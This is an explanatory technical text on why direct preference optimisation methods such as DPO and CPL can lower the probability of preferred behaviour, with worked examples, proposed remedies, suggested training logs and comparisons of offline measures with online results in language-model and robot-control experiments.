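A loss that permits many policies leaves it to the training process to pick one, and training can pick a policy that has largely abandoned the recorded behaviour. Suppose a policy starts with probability 0.4 on the chosen behaviour (the preferred one in a pair), 0.4 on the rejected one and 0.2 on everything else. After training, the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.79. With $\beta = 1$ and the starting policy as the reference policy, the DPO margin is

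$$\log\frac{0.2}{0.4} - \log\frac{0.01}{0.4} = -0.69 + 3.69 = 3.00.$$

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049, but the chosen behaviour is half as likely as before. If only that behaviour opens the drawer, the success rate in rollouts falls from 40% to 20%.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training while the preference loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

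### When a gradient step raises the chosen probability

The DPO loss allows the change from 0.4 to 0.2, but a gradient step need not produce it. Give every response its own free parameter, a logit $z_i$, with $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The denominator cancels in the margin, which depends only on $z_w - z_l$. A gradient step on one pair therefore raises $z_w$ by some amount $\delta$, lowers $z_l$ by the same amount, and leaves every other logit alone. For a small step,

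$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \delta\,(1 - \pi_w + \pi_l),$$

which is always positive. Larger steps raise the chosen probability too. If the steps add up to $\delta = 1.5$, the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.86, 0.04 and 0.10. The loss is again 0.049, but now the chosen behaviour is more than four times as likely as in the first example.

With a single pair, displacement requires responses to share parameters, so that an update aimed at one response also affects others. With several pairs, a response chosen in one comparison can also lose probability because it is rejected in another. Neural networks share nearly all their parameters between responses, and how training changes each response's probability depends on how those parameters are shared.

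### How a robot's action moves past both recorded actions

A policy with continuous actions shows the effect in its simplest form, because all its actions share one parameter. Take a Gaussian policy in a single state, with mean $\mu$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. The log-probability of an action $a$ is $-(a-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Subtracting the value for the rejected action $a^-$ from the value for the chosen action $a^+$ gives

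$$\log \pi(a^+) - \log \pi(a^-) = \frac{a^+ - a^-}{\sigma^2}\left(\mu - \frac{a^+ + a^-}{2}\right).$$

The squared terms in $\mu$ have cancelled, so the difference is linear in the mean. With a chosen action of 0.6, a rejected action of 0.4 and $\sigma = 0.2$, it equals $5(\mu - 0.5)$. The CPL loss with $\alpha = 1$ keeps falling as the mean passes both actions:

| Mean $\mu$ | Density at the chosen action, relative to the peak | CPL loss |
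|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.00004 | 0.007 |

At a mean of 1.5, the policy almost never takes an action near either recorded one. A reference policy doesn't prevent this. If it has the same $\sigma$ and a mean of $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, the DPO margin is $5\beta(\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}})$, which also grows without limit as $\mu$ increases.

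Disagreement among the labels limits how far the mean moves. If the action 0.6 wins 90% of its comparisons with 0.4, the loss is lowest where $5(\mu - 0.5) = \log 9$, at a mean of about 0.94, which is still well past the better action. A scripted labeller that never errs always prefers the same action in this pair, so its labels set no such limit.

Hejna and colleagues address the problem with a bias regulariser, which they adapted from An and colleagues. It multiplies the score of the rejected segment by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

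$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)} + e^{\lambda S_\theta(\sigma^-)}}\right].$$

In the Gaussian example, the loss is now lowest where $(\mu - a^+)^2 - \lambda(\mu - a^-)^2$ is lowest, which is at

$$\mu = a^+ + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(a^+ - a^-).$$

For $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Hejna and colleagues used on MetaWorld, the mean stops at 0.8. It overshoots the chosen action by the distance between the two recorded actions, regardless of $\sigma$ and $\alpha$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ it would stop at 2.4, and with $\lambda = 0$, which is plain behaviour cloning of the chosen action, it would stop at 0.6.

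The regulariser also gives different losses to policies that have the same ordinary loss. In the earlier three-action example, $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ and $[0.1, 0.1, 0.8]$ both had a loss of 0.69 per comparison. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, their losses are 0.88 and 1.43, so training favours the policy that keeps its probability on the recorded actions. Hejna and colleagues prove more generally that if two comparisons have the same CPL loss, the one whose segments are less likely under the policy has the higher regularised loss.

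One drawback is that the learned policy is biased. Suppose there are only two actions, with rewards of 1 and −1, and unlimited labels. Ordinary CPL with $\alpha = 1$ learns to take the better action 88% of the time, which is correct under the preference model. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it learns to take that action about 93% of the time. The error is harmless here, but the proof that CPL recovers the optimal policy no longer applies.

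A more serious limitation is that the mean stops at 0.8 only if both actions belong to the same state. The two segments in a robot comparison usually pass through different states. In a state that only the rejected segment visits, the loss pushes the mean away from the rejected action and nothing pulls it back. If the policy could set its mean separately in each state, that push would have no limit for any $\lambda$ above zero. Something else in training has to limit the mean there, such as bounds on the outputs or the network's tendency to give similar outputs in nearby states. Comparing every segment with every other also helps, because most segments then win some comparisons, and the loss pulls the mean toward their actions as well as pushing it away.

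Hejna and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ on the drawer-opening task. CPL generally did well with every value they tried, but they found that more tuning, particularly of $\lambda$, would have raised the score. They also tested two alternatives to the bias regulariser, one that adds a behaviour-cloning term to the loss and one that measures log-probabilities relative to a cloned policy. The bias regulariser did best in their experiments. These results are reasonable support for starting with $\lambda = 0.5$ on MetaWorld, but one task is not enough to show that the choice hardly matters.

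### When the two responses are too similar

The closer together the two actions are, the farther the mean has to move to reach a given margin. For a margin of 3 with $\sigma = 0.2$, it must move $0.12/(a^+ - a^-)$ past their midpoint. If the chosen action is 1.0 and the rejected action is 0, the mean needs to reach only 0.62, well short of the chosen action. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, it has to reach 6.5, far beyond both actions.

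Razin and colleagues found the same geometry in language models. Their first experiment was small enough to rule out most other explanations. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word) saying whether it agreed. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten randomly chosen prompts.

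Training OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the average probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. Earlier work had attributed such drops to long responses, multiple training examples or limited model capacity. These experiments used a single training example with one-token responses, and a model with billions of parameters should have enough capacity to learn one token.

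A language model computes a vector $h$, called a hidden embedding, from the text so far. Each token also has its own vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector with $h$. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" raises $h$. Raising it by 2 lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, but it raises the logit of "Yes" by 2. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 before training, they would be 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76 after it. The logit margin of "No" over "Never" has grown by 2, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

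Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form. The change in $h$ points along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors align best with that difference. When the two tokens have similar meanings, the shared part of their vectors cancels, and the remaining difference can point in almost any direction.

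For longer responses, the theory leads to a score that researchers can compute before training. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each token of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

If $H^+ = (3, 0)$ and $H^- = (4, 1)$, the score is $12 - 9 = 3$. With the same $H^+$ and $H^- = (0, 3)$, the score is −9. Higher scores predict more displacement. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, which isn't true of a real network, so the score needed an empirical test.

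Razin and colleagues took subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the CHES ranking and trained a separate model on each. The ranking matched the amount of displacement exactly, and on the lowest-scoring pairs the chosen responses became more likely. Two simpler measures of similarity, the edit distance between the two responses and the inner product of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

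They then tried to make two models safer. For each unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, the model generated two responses, and a judge model classified each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. Training with DPO on these pairs should have made refusals more common, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. The training therefore mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another, much like "No" over "Never".

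This is strong evidence that displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. The setting also makes harm likely, because a response to an unsafe prompt is either a refusal or not. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

Filtering out similar pairs, by training on only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, prevented the fall and raised refusals by more than adding an imitation term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals fell again beyond that, so the method discards most of the dataset. For a robot, the discarded pairs might be the ones that distinguish a good grasp from a slightly better one. CHES also relies on a language model's embeddings. A cruder equivalent for robot data would be to drop pairs of segments that start in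 nearly the same state and contain nearly the same actions.

### The squeezing effect

Chosen behaviour can lose probability for reasons other than similarity. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) observe that nearly every response they tracked became less likely during DPO, including paraphrases of the chosen response, so the lost probability must have moved to other responses. They attribute this to the squeezing effect, which occurs when training pushes down a response that was already unlikely.

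Consider one softmax over tokens or discrete actions, and a single step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of a rejected option $l$. Differentiating the softmax shows that the step raises the logit of every other option $i$ by $\eta \pi_i$, so options that were already likely get the largest increase. After normalisation, the change for each of them is

$$\Delta \log \pi_i \approx \eta\,\Big(\pi_i + \pi_l - \sum_j \pi_j^2\Big).$$

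An option gains only if its probability exceeds $\sum_j \pi_j^2 - \pi_l$. For example, if five options have probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01 and training pushes down the last one, the threshold is about 0.41, so only the first option gains. A step of $\eta = 1$ changes the probabilities to 0.71, 0.16, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.002. The first option gains 0.11, of which less than 0.01 comes from the rejected option and the rest from options that no label marked as rejected. The formula also explains why squeezing is worse when the distribution is more peaked and when the rejected option is less likely, two trends that Ren and Sutherland report.

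The earlier result, that a step on a pair leaves the other logits unchanged, depended on the chosen and rejected responses belonging to the same softmax, where the upward push on one cancelled the side effects of the downward push on the other. The pushes don't cancel this way when they act in different contexts. Two texts no longer share a context after the first token where they differ, and two robot segments usually pass through different states. In a state that only the rejected segment visits, the downward push acts alone. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when one accounts for both pushes and the sequence of tokens.

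A Gaussian policy with a learned standard deviation can concentrate probability much as a softmax policy does. Lowering the likelihood of an action more than one standard deviation from the mean narrows the distribution around the actions that were already most likely.

To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons and repeatedly measured the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Over eight epochs of DPO (passes through the data), the log-probabilities of the tracked responses fell. The log-probability of the model's most likely tokens, picked at each position along the preferred response, rose from −113 to −63. Plain imitation training had raised the preferred responses themselves by less, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens need not form a good response, and Ren and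 Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also links the downward pushes to falling log-probabilities for the two responses and to more repetition.

Their remedy is to raise the probability of the rejected response before DPO lowers it. They first train the model to imitate both responses in each pair, then run DPO as usual. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the standard model, winning 47% of comparisons against it. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, the benefit had shrunk, with win rates of 67% and 54%.

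Robotics researchers already do something similar. Hejna and colleagues spent the first 200,000 of 500,000 training steps cloning all the recorded segments, preferred or not, before switching to CPL. This initial cloning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They suggest that it helps most when unfamiliar actions are especially harmful. The drawback is that the policy first learns poor behaviour, which the preference stage then has to remove.

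### Using responses from the current policy

Another way to avoid unlikely rejected responses is to sample both responses from the policy being trained. Yan, Miao and colleagues argue for this in *3D-Properties* (2024), after describing three features of DPO: the probability of the rejected response drops sharply, training degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability spreads to unseen responses.

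The argument uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each response's probability. The ratio of the rejected response's gradient to the chosen one's is $-\pi_w/\pi_l$, so when the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, the loss is 20 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability. As that probability approaches zero, the rejected response's gradient grows without limit and the chosen response's gradient vanishes.

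The inference from this to actual training is weaker than it looks, because training adjusts a network's parameters, not its output probabilities. A given change in log-probability moves a probability of 0.01 only a twentieth as far as it moves one of 0.2, which cancels the larger gradient on the smaller probability. The two responses' gradients with respect to their log-probabilities are equal and opposite, and both shrink as the margin grows. The dispersion that Yan and colleagues describe must therefore come from shared parameters, and they also point out that the two responses often have many tokens in common.

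Their experiments are stronger evidence. In a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, the probability a small network gave to the chosen responses rose at first, then fell as unseen responses became more likely. This shift was mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started with a probability of 0.12, as if sampled from the policy, and worse when they started at 0.02.

They then trained two Baichuan2 language models on mathematics problems. For the "own" responses, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight that the model had generated. For the "outside" responses, the chosen ones were the dataset's solutions and the rejected ones were another model's answers. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

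| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

DPO lowered the smaller model's score when the rejected responses came from outside the model, and barely raised it when only the chosen responses came from outside. The larger model did nearly as well when trained entirely on outside responses as when trained entirely on its own. Response quality also differed between the rows, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of response probability.

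Fresh responses don't help with the other mechanism, though. The models that stopped refusing unsafe prompts had trained on pairs they generated themselves. Such pairs are less likely to contain an improbable rejected response, but more likely to contain two responses that closely resemble each other. In robot control, fresh segments also require running the policy in the simulator and labelling the results, so the training is no longer offline.

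### Weakening the push against the rejected response

If the data must stay fixed, one can change the loss instead. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO margin by a factor $f$ slightly below 1, much as CPL does with $\lambda$. By their calculation, one training step changes the chosen log-probability by $(1-f)\,u_1$ more than an ordinary DPO step would, and a smoothed version of ordering accuracy by $(1-f)\,u_2$ more. The sign of $u_1$ depends on whether the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions.

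For a Llama-3-8B model on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, $u_1$ was positive for 71% of pairs and $u_2$ was negative for 82%. Lowering $f$ therefore usually makes the chosen response more likely but worsens the model's ordering of pairs.

Values of $f$ near 1 worked best. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded the answers, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 with ordinary DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. With $f = 1.05$, the model quickly began to produce unreadable output. The Gaussian example may explain this. For any factor above 1, the squared terms no longer keep the mean near the chosen action, and the loss can fall without limit as the mean moves away in either direction.

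Keeping the chosen responses likely did not reliably improve the MT-Bench score. With $f = 0.95$, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, far below DPO's 19.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the model gives the responses higher probability. Yet at the same $f$, the MT-Bench score was slightly below DPO's for Llama-3-8B and equal to it for Qwen 2-7B.

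Yan and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Flex-DPO, which gives the rejected response its own, smaller $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 for the chosen response, poem-writing stopped improving once $\beta$ for the rejected response fell below 0.08. They warn that setting it too low turns preference training into imitation.

The factor that works best for language models could be almost useless for robots with continuous actions. In the Gaussian example, the formula for $\lambda$ also gives the stopping point under DPO-Shift. A factor of 0.95 would stop the mean at 4.4, whereas CPL's value of 0.5 would stop it at 0.8.

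### Adding an imitation term

A more direct remedy is to add a term $-\alpha_{\text{im}} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the loss, which rewards the policy for making the chosen response likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, examine its cost. The combined gradient pushes the chosen log-probability up with strength

$$\beta\,\big(1 - \operatorname{logistic}(m)\big) + \alpha_{\text{im}}.$$

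With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha_{\text{im}} = 1$, the imitation part is at least ten times as strong as the preference part. The preference part also weakens as the margin grows, while the imitation part stays constant. In a language-model run, the imitation part pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference policy. In calculated loss surfaces, setting $\alpha_{\text{im}}$ to 0.1 or less did not fix DPO's problem.

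The term has a further drawback for robots. The preferred segment is only the better of two, so if a poor controller produced both, the policy learns to copy poor behaviour. The term makes most sense when the preferred segments are good in their own right.

A narrower remedy, DPO-Positive, penalises the policy only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference policy. In a toy problem, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive stopped the chosen response's probability from falling but sometimes barely raised it, and that unseen responses still gained probability.

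The paper's own method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda_{\text{mix}} \pi_\theta + (1-\lambda_{\text{mix}})\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The mixture cannot fall to zero, which limits how much suppressing the rejected response can reduce the loss. In the opening example, with $\lambda_{\text{mix}} = 0.5$, the mixture goes from 0.4 to 0.205. The loss then rises from 0.693 to 0.706 instead of falling to 0.049, so minimizing the loss no longer favors that change. With a single pair and this $\lambda_{\text{mix}}$, the chosen probability can never drop below half its starting value as long as every step lowers the loss.

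On an instruction-following benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.7 with DPO, 73.5 with the imitation term and 74.3 with Bounded DPO. On school mathematics, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.5 with DPO, 26.9 with the imitation term and 30.0 with Bounded DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence, but the imitation term did not consistently improve scores.

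Researchers disagree about whether the loss is at fault. Cho and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the form of the loss, which can approach its minimum through suppression of the rejected response alone. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, argues that preference optimisation is not inherently flawed and attributes the problem to an oversized gradient from "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. DPO is designed to give less weight to pairs it has already separated, but it measures separation relative to the reference policy. Every margin is therefore zero at the start of training, and an easy negative gets the same weight as any other rejected response. The free-logit example suggests that both accounts are partly right. The form of the loss makes displacement possible, but whether training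 produces it depends on how the network shares parameters and which pairs are chosen.

### What to log during training

The loss and the margin can both improve throughout a run that ends badly, so the first metrics to add are the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected behaviour, logged separately. Displacement appears as both averages falling while the gap between them widens. The averages should also be logged for held-out pairs, since Yang, Jiang and colleagues found displacement on test data as well as training data.

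Cho and colleagues also track the logarithm of the two responses' combined probability. In the opening example, it falls from −0.22 to −1.56, so probability is leaving the pair. This measure is harder to interpret for long texts. A response with a log-probability of −130 has a probability of about $10^{-56}$, so nearly all the probability was outside the dataset to begin with. It is more useful to know whether that probability was on similar responses.

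A probing set can help show where the lost probability goes. Every 25 updates, Ren and Sutherland measured the probabilities of paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to unrelated questions, random word sequences, and the model's most probable tokens. If paraphrases of the chosen response hold steady while the response itself falls, the displacement may be benign. If everything falls except the most probable tokens, squeezing is the likelier explanation. For a robot policy, the probing set would be small variations on the recorded actions, scored at the recorded states.

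For a Gaussian policy, log-probability alone can hide the direction of an error. In the earlier example, means of 0.5 and 0.7 give the chosen action the same log-probability, but the first falls short of it and the second has gone past. When both actions were recorded in nearly the same state, a signed measure distinguishes them:

$$k = \frac{\langle \mu - a^+,\; a^+ - a^- \rangle}{\lVert a^+ - a^- \rVert^2}.$$

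Here $k$ is 0 when the mean is at the chosen action, −1 when it is at the rejected one, and positive when it has overshot the chosen action. With CPL at $\lambda = 0.5$, $k$ should settle near 1 on an isolated pair, so values of 5 or 10 would mean that the regulariser isn't limiting the overshoot. It also helps to log how often the policy's outputs reach the limits of the action range and, if the policy learns its standard deviation, whether that is shrinking toward zero.

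None of these quantities has an established threshold for stopping training, partly because the size of a drop in probability doesn't show where the probability went. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it moved to variants such as "yes" in lower case. For Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell only from 0.65 to 0.44, but probability moved to "yes" and "Yeah", which mean the opposite. The logs are more useful for choosing which checkpoints to keep. If the chosen log-probability rises and then falls, as in the toy model of Yan and colleagues, saving the policy at both the peak and the end allows an online test to compare the two, and it may rank them differently from the preference loss.

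## What happened when offline measures were compared with online results

Only a few experiments report both an offline measure and a score for the trained policy's own behaviour, and they differ in how directly the researchers could measure the true reward. In one case they computed it for every possible action before training. In simulated control they could compute it for any episode they ran. With language models they usually had to rely on another model's judgement.

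### A task with every action scored

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?*, trained one language model to choose tools for another. The second model, Qwen3-8B, answers multiple-choice questions about DNA sequences and stays fixed. Four tools can analyse the sequences for it. One computes their composition, one scans for binding sites of known proteins, one scores splice sites, and one compares each sequence with labelled examples. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reads the question and picks any subset of the tools, including none, so it has 16 possible actions. Its prompt identifies the tools only by number, so it can learn what each one is good for only from training.

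The reward for choosing a subset $a$ with $|a|$ tools is

$$r = \pm 1 + 0.1 - 0.05\,|a|,$$

with +1 if Qwen3-8B then answers correctly and −1 if it doesn't. A correct answer earns 1.10 with no tools and 0.90 with all four. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with all 16 subsets on each of 2,002 training questions, 32,032 runs in total, and stored the results. They therefore knew the exact reward of every action on every training question.

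DPO was trained on the best labels this table could supply, because the chosen response for each question was the subset with the highest reward. The trained policies were then tested on 3,590 new questions from the GenomeQA benchmark.

| How the tools were chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No tools | 39.28% |
| DPO | 39.33% |
| Imitation of the best subset | 42.17% |
| GRPO | 45.46% |
| All four tools every time | 49.39% |
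| FGPO | 52.62% |
| Best subset for each question | 77.41% |

DPO's advantage over using no tools is about two questions, no more than the difference between two runs of the evaluation. When Liu and colleagues called Qwen3-8B live instead of reading stored answers, DPO and using no tools both scored 39.33%. The DPO policy had almost entirely stopped choosing tools. It never averaged more than 0.10 tools per question across three values of $\beta$ and seven checkpoints in all. The table reports the best of the seven checkpoints, picked on the test questions, which favors DPO. Choosing a random subset of tools scored about 45%.

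The cause was the mix of chosen answers, 58.1% of which were the empty set. It was chosen so often because the reward breaks ties in favor of fewer tools. If Qwen3-8B is right without help, the empty set is best, since any tool lowers the reward by 0.05. If Qwen3-8B is wrong with every subset, the empty set is again best, because it avoids that penalty. These two cases make up 39.3% and 22.6% of the test questions, so the empty set has the highest reward on 61.9% of them.

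A policy can lower the DPO loss substantially by favouring the empty set on every question. If the rejected subset in each pair is picked at random from the other 15, the empty set is the chosen answer in 58.1% of pairs and the rejected one in only 2.8%. Raising its margin over the other subsets to about 3 on every question cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.38, even though the policy has learned nothing about when a tool helps. With $\beta = 0.3$, that margin multiplies the empty set's odds against each other subset by more than 20,000 compared with the reference policy, so the empty set will nearly always be the most likely output.

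The labels also leave out how much each choice matters. When no subset helps, the empty set beats a single tool by 0.05. When one tool turns a wrong answer into a right one, it beats the empty set by 1.95. A preference dataset records each as one win. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller would pick the better option only 51% of the time when the gap is 0.05, so how often each option won would carry some information about the size of the gap. That information is lost when the labeller always picks the option with the higher reward.

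An obvious offline measure, how often a policy picks the best subset of tools, would have ranked FGPO below a policy that never uses a tool. Using no tools is the best choice on 61.9% of the test questions, and the no-tool policy gets all of those right by this measure. FGPO picks the empty set on only 0.2% of the questions, so it can match the best subset on at most about 38%. Yet FGPO answers 13 percentage points more questions correctly, because an unnecessary tool usually does little harm, while a missing one often leads to a wrong answer.

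Unlike likelihood displacement, this failure moved probability to the most common answer in the dataset, the empty set. It is unclear whether the remedies for displacement would help, since keeping the policy close to the chosen answers also keeps it close to the empty set. Plain imitation of the best subsets had nearly the same problem. The imitating policy gave the empty set an average probability of 42%, but the empty set was its most likely answer on 93% of questions.

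Liu and colleagues' method, FGPO, uses the whole table. It raises the policy's average reward over all 16 subsets, so a question that needs a tool to be answered correctly counts for much more than one that no subset gets right. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of actions for each question (six here) and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. It also learned from true outcomes, although its reward didn't penalize tool use, and it still did worse than using every tool on every question. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose six samples all earn the same reward, and the share of such groups rose from 67% to 80% during training. Its test accuracy peaked about three-eighths of the way through the run and then stayed flat, while its reward on the training questions rose by another 21%. Even a measure computed from true outcomes can therefore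 keep improving after the policy has stopped getting better on new questions.

The reward was exact, but each question involved only one choice, so the experiment doesn't show how errors build up over an episode. The penalty for using tools also helped create the imbalance. Without it, many subsets would tie for best, and the chosen answers would depend on how the researchers broke the ties. Liu and colleagues retrained FGPO, but not DPO, without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the collapse a different reward would have prevented. The DPO policy also stayed within 0.41 points of the no-tool score on three benchmarks with five answering models, but this adds little evidence, because a policy that calls no tools gets the no-tool score whichever model answers.

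### Reward models that predict differently and policies that perform alike

A robot simulator has too many states and actions for such a table, so the true reward comes from rollouts. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested five ways of learning a reward model, each of which could request up to 60 preference labels. A scripted labeller compared 50-step segments using their true returns. The 12 tasks come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour for offline reinforcement learning, and include walking and hopping robots, a simulated hand that twirls a pen, and a maze.

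The offline measure was the average log-likelihood of held-out comparisons, which is the preference loss with its sign reversed. The study's own method, PreferenceEKF, updates a neural network with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for revising an estimate with each new observation. To make this practical, it adjusts 200 numbers that control the whole network instead of adjusting every parameter separately. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences at least as well as the other four methods, averaged over the tasks and 12 runs.

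The researchers then used each reward model to add rewards to the recorded data and trained policies with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Training lasted a million steps, and every 50,000 steps they ran the current policy for five episodes. The differences in likelihood between the reward models did not appear in the policies' returns. Averaged over the tasks, the returns for every reward model were equal to or slightly below those of policies trained with the true reward.

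This may be partly because likelihood depends on the scale of the predicted rewards, which need not affect the policy. Suppose the true returns of two segments differ by 1, so the labeller prefers the better one 73% of the time. A reward model that predicts this gap correctly has an average loss of 0.58. A model that triples every reward has a loss of 0.86, which is worse than guessing. But both models rank all behaviour identically, and the researchers normalised the rewards before training the policies, which removes a constant factor. On one walking task the five methods did differ in calibration, meaning how closely their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies, and such differences can affect likelihood without affecting the policy.

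The results also depend on the recorded data. The researchers note that offline algorithms largely ignore the rewards when the recordings contain only expert behaviour, and that on some benchmarks even wrong rewards are enough to train a good policy. They therefore trained two reference policies per task, one with the true rewards and one with every reward set to zero. On most tasks, policies trained with the learned rewards scored between the two.

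With five training runs per method and five episodes per evaluation, the results rule out only large differences between the policies, and averaging over tasks can hide a task on which the better reward model helped. The policies were also trained in two stages, with a reward model fitted first, so the results show that the reward model's likelihood poorly predicted how well policies trained on it performed, but they do not directly test DPO or CPL.

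### Direct training that worked in simulation

CPL's experiments are evidence that a direct preference objective can produce good policies from fixed data. Hejna and colleagues trained on six MetaWorld tasks, using recordings of deliberately mediocre policies whose success rates ranged from 16% on pressing a button to 60% on opening a drawer. For each task, they recorded 2,500 episodes with noise added to the actions and cut them into 64-step segments.

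The CPL experiments used two kinds of dataset. The sparse one had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, with each segment appearing once. The dense one compared every pair of 2,500 segments, giving about 3.1 million comparisons. The main baseline was P-IQL, which learns a reward model from the same comparisons and then trains a policy on it with IQL. A second baseline, PPO, also collected 3.84 million extra state-action pairs by acting in the simulator during training, so it used about 4 times as much data as CPL in the sparse setting and 25 times as much in the dense one.

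With the simulator's state as input, CPL had the highest success rate on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons, and it did better still with dense ones. PPO did not consistently beat it despite the extra data, though Hejna and colleagues found PPO hard to tune. CPL's advantage shrank when the policies used 64-by-64-pixel images instead. With dense comparisons, it beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one, and with sparse comparisons the two were about equal on most tasks. CPL also consistently beat behaviour cloning on the best recorded episodes, selected by true reward, so it did more than find the good episodes and copy them.

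These success rates depend on how Hejna and colleagues scored each run. Every 5,000 training steps (2,500 for image-based policies), they ran the policy for 25 episodes. They averaged the results over eight neighbouring checkpoints (200 episodes), then over the training runs, of which there were four for state-based policies and three for image-based ones. They reported the highest value of this average during training because methods like CPL can overfit if training continues too long, whereas P-IQL often needs longer to reach its best. This is stricter than taking each run's best checkpoint separately, but it assumes that training can be stopped at the right moment, which they identified here using rollouts in the simulator.

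Taking the highest point also inflates the figures a little. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50% throughout a state-based run, chance variation between episodes would raise the peak to roughly 53%. The inflation is similar for every method, so it affects comparisons between methods less than the absolute numbers.

Hejna and colleagues compared methods by success rate, so their experiments don't establish that a lower preference loss means a better policy. When they used more comparisons per segment on a fixed set of 5,000 segments, CPL improved on every task except sliding a plate, but P-IQL sometimes got worse. P-IQL's reward-model loss was a useful clue to why. On the door-opening task, it ended near zero with 2 comparisons per segment and near 0.16 with 16, and Hejna and colleagues concluded that the reward model was underfitting. That seems plausible, although the two losses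 come from different sets of comparisons, and the near-zero loss on the smaller set could partly be memorisation.

The labels may have favoured CPL, since they followed the regret model that CPL assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that these labels should have helped P-IQL too. In their maximum-entropy setting, a reward equal to the advantage has the same best policy as the original reward, and it is easier to learn from because it already accounts for future rewards. Tests with human labels avoid this possible bias, and their results were mixed. The table shows scores on four D4RL datasets, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Preference Transformer is another two-stage method, which uses a transformer as its reward model.

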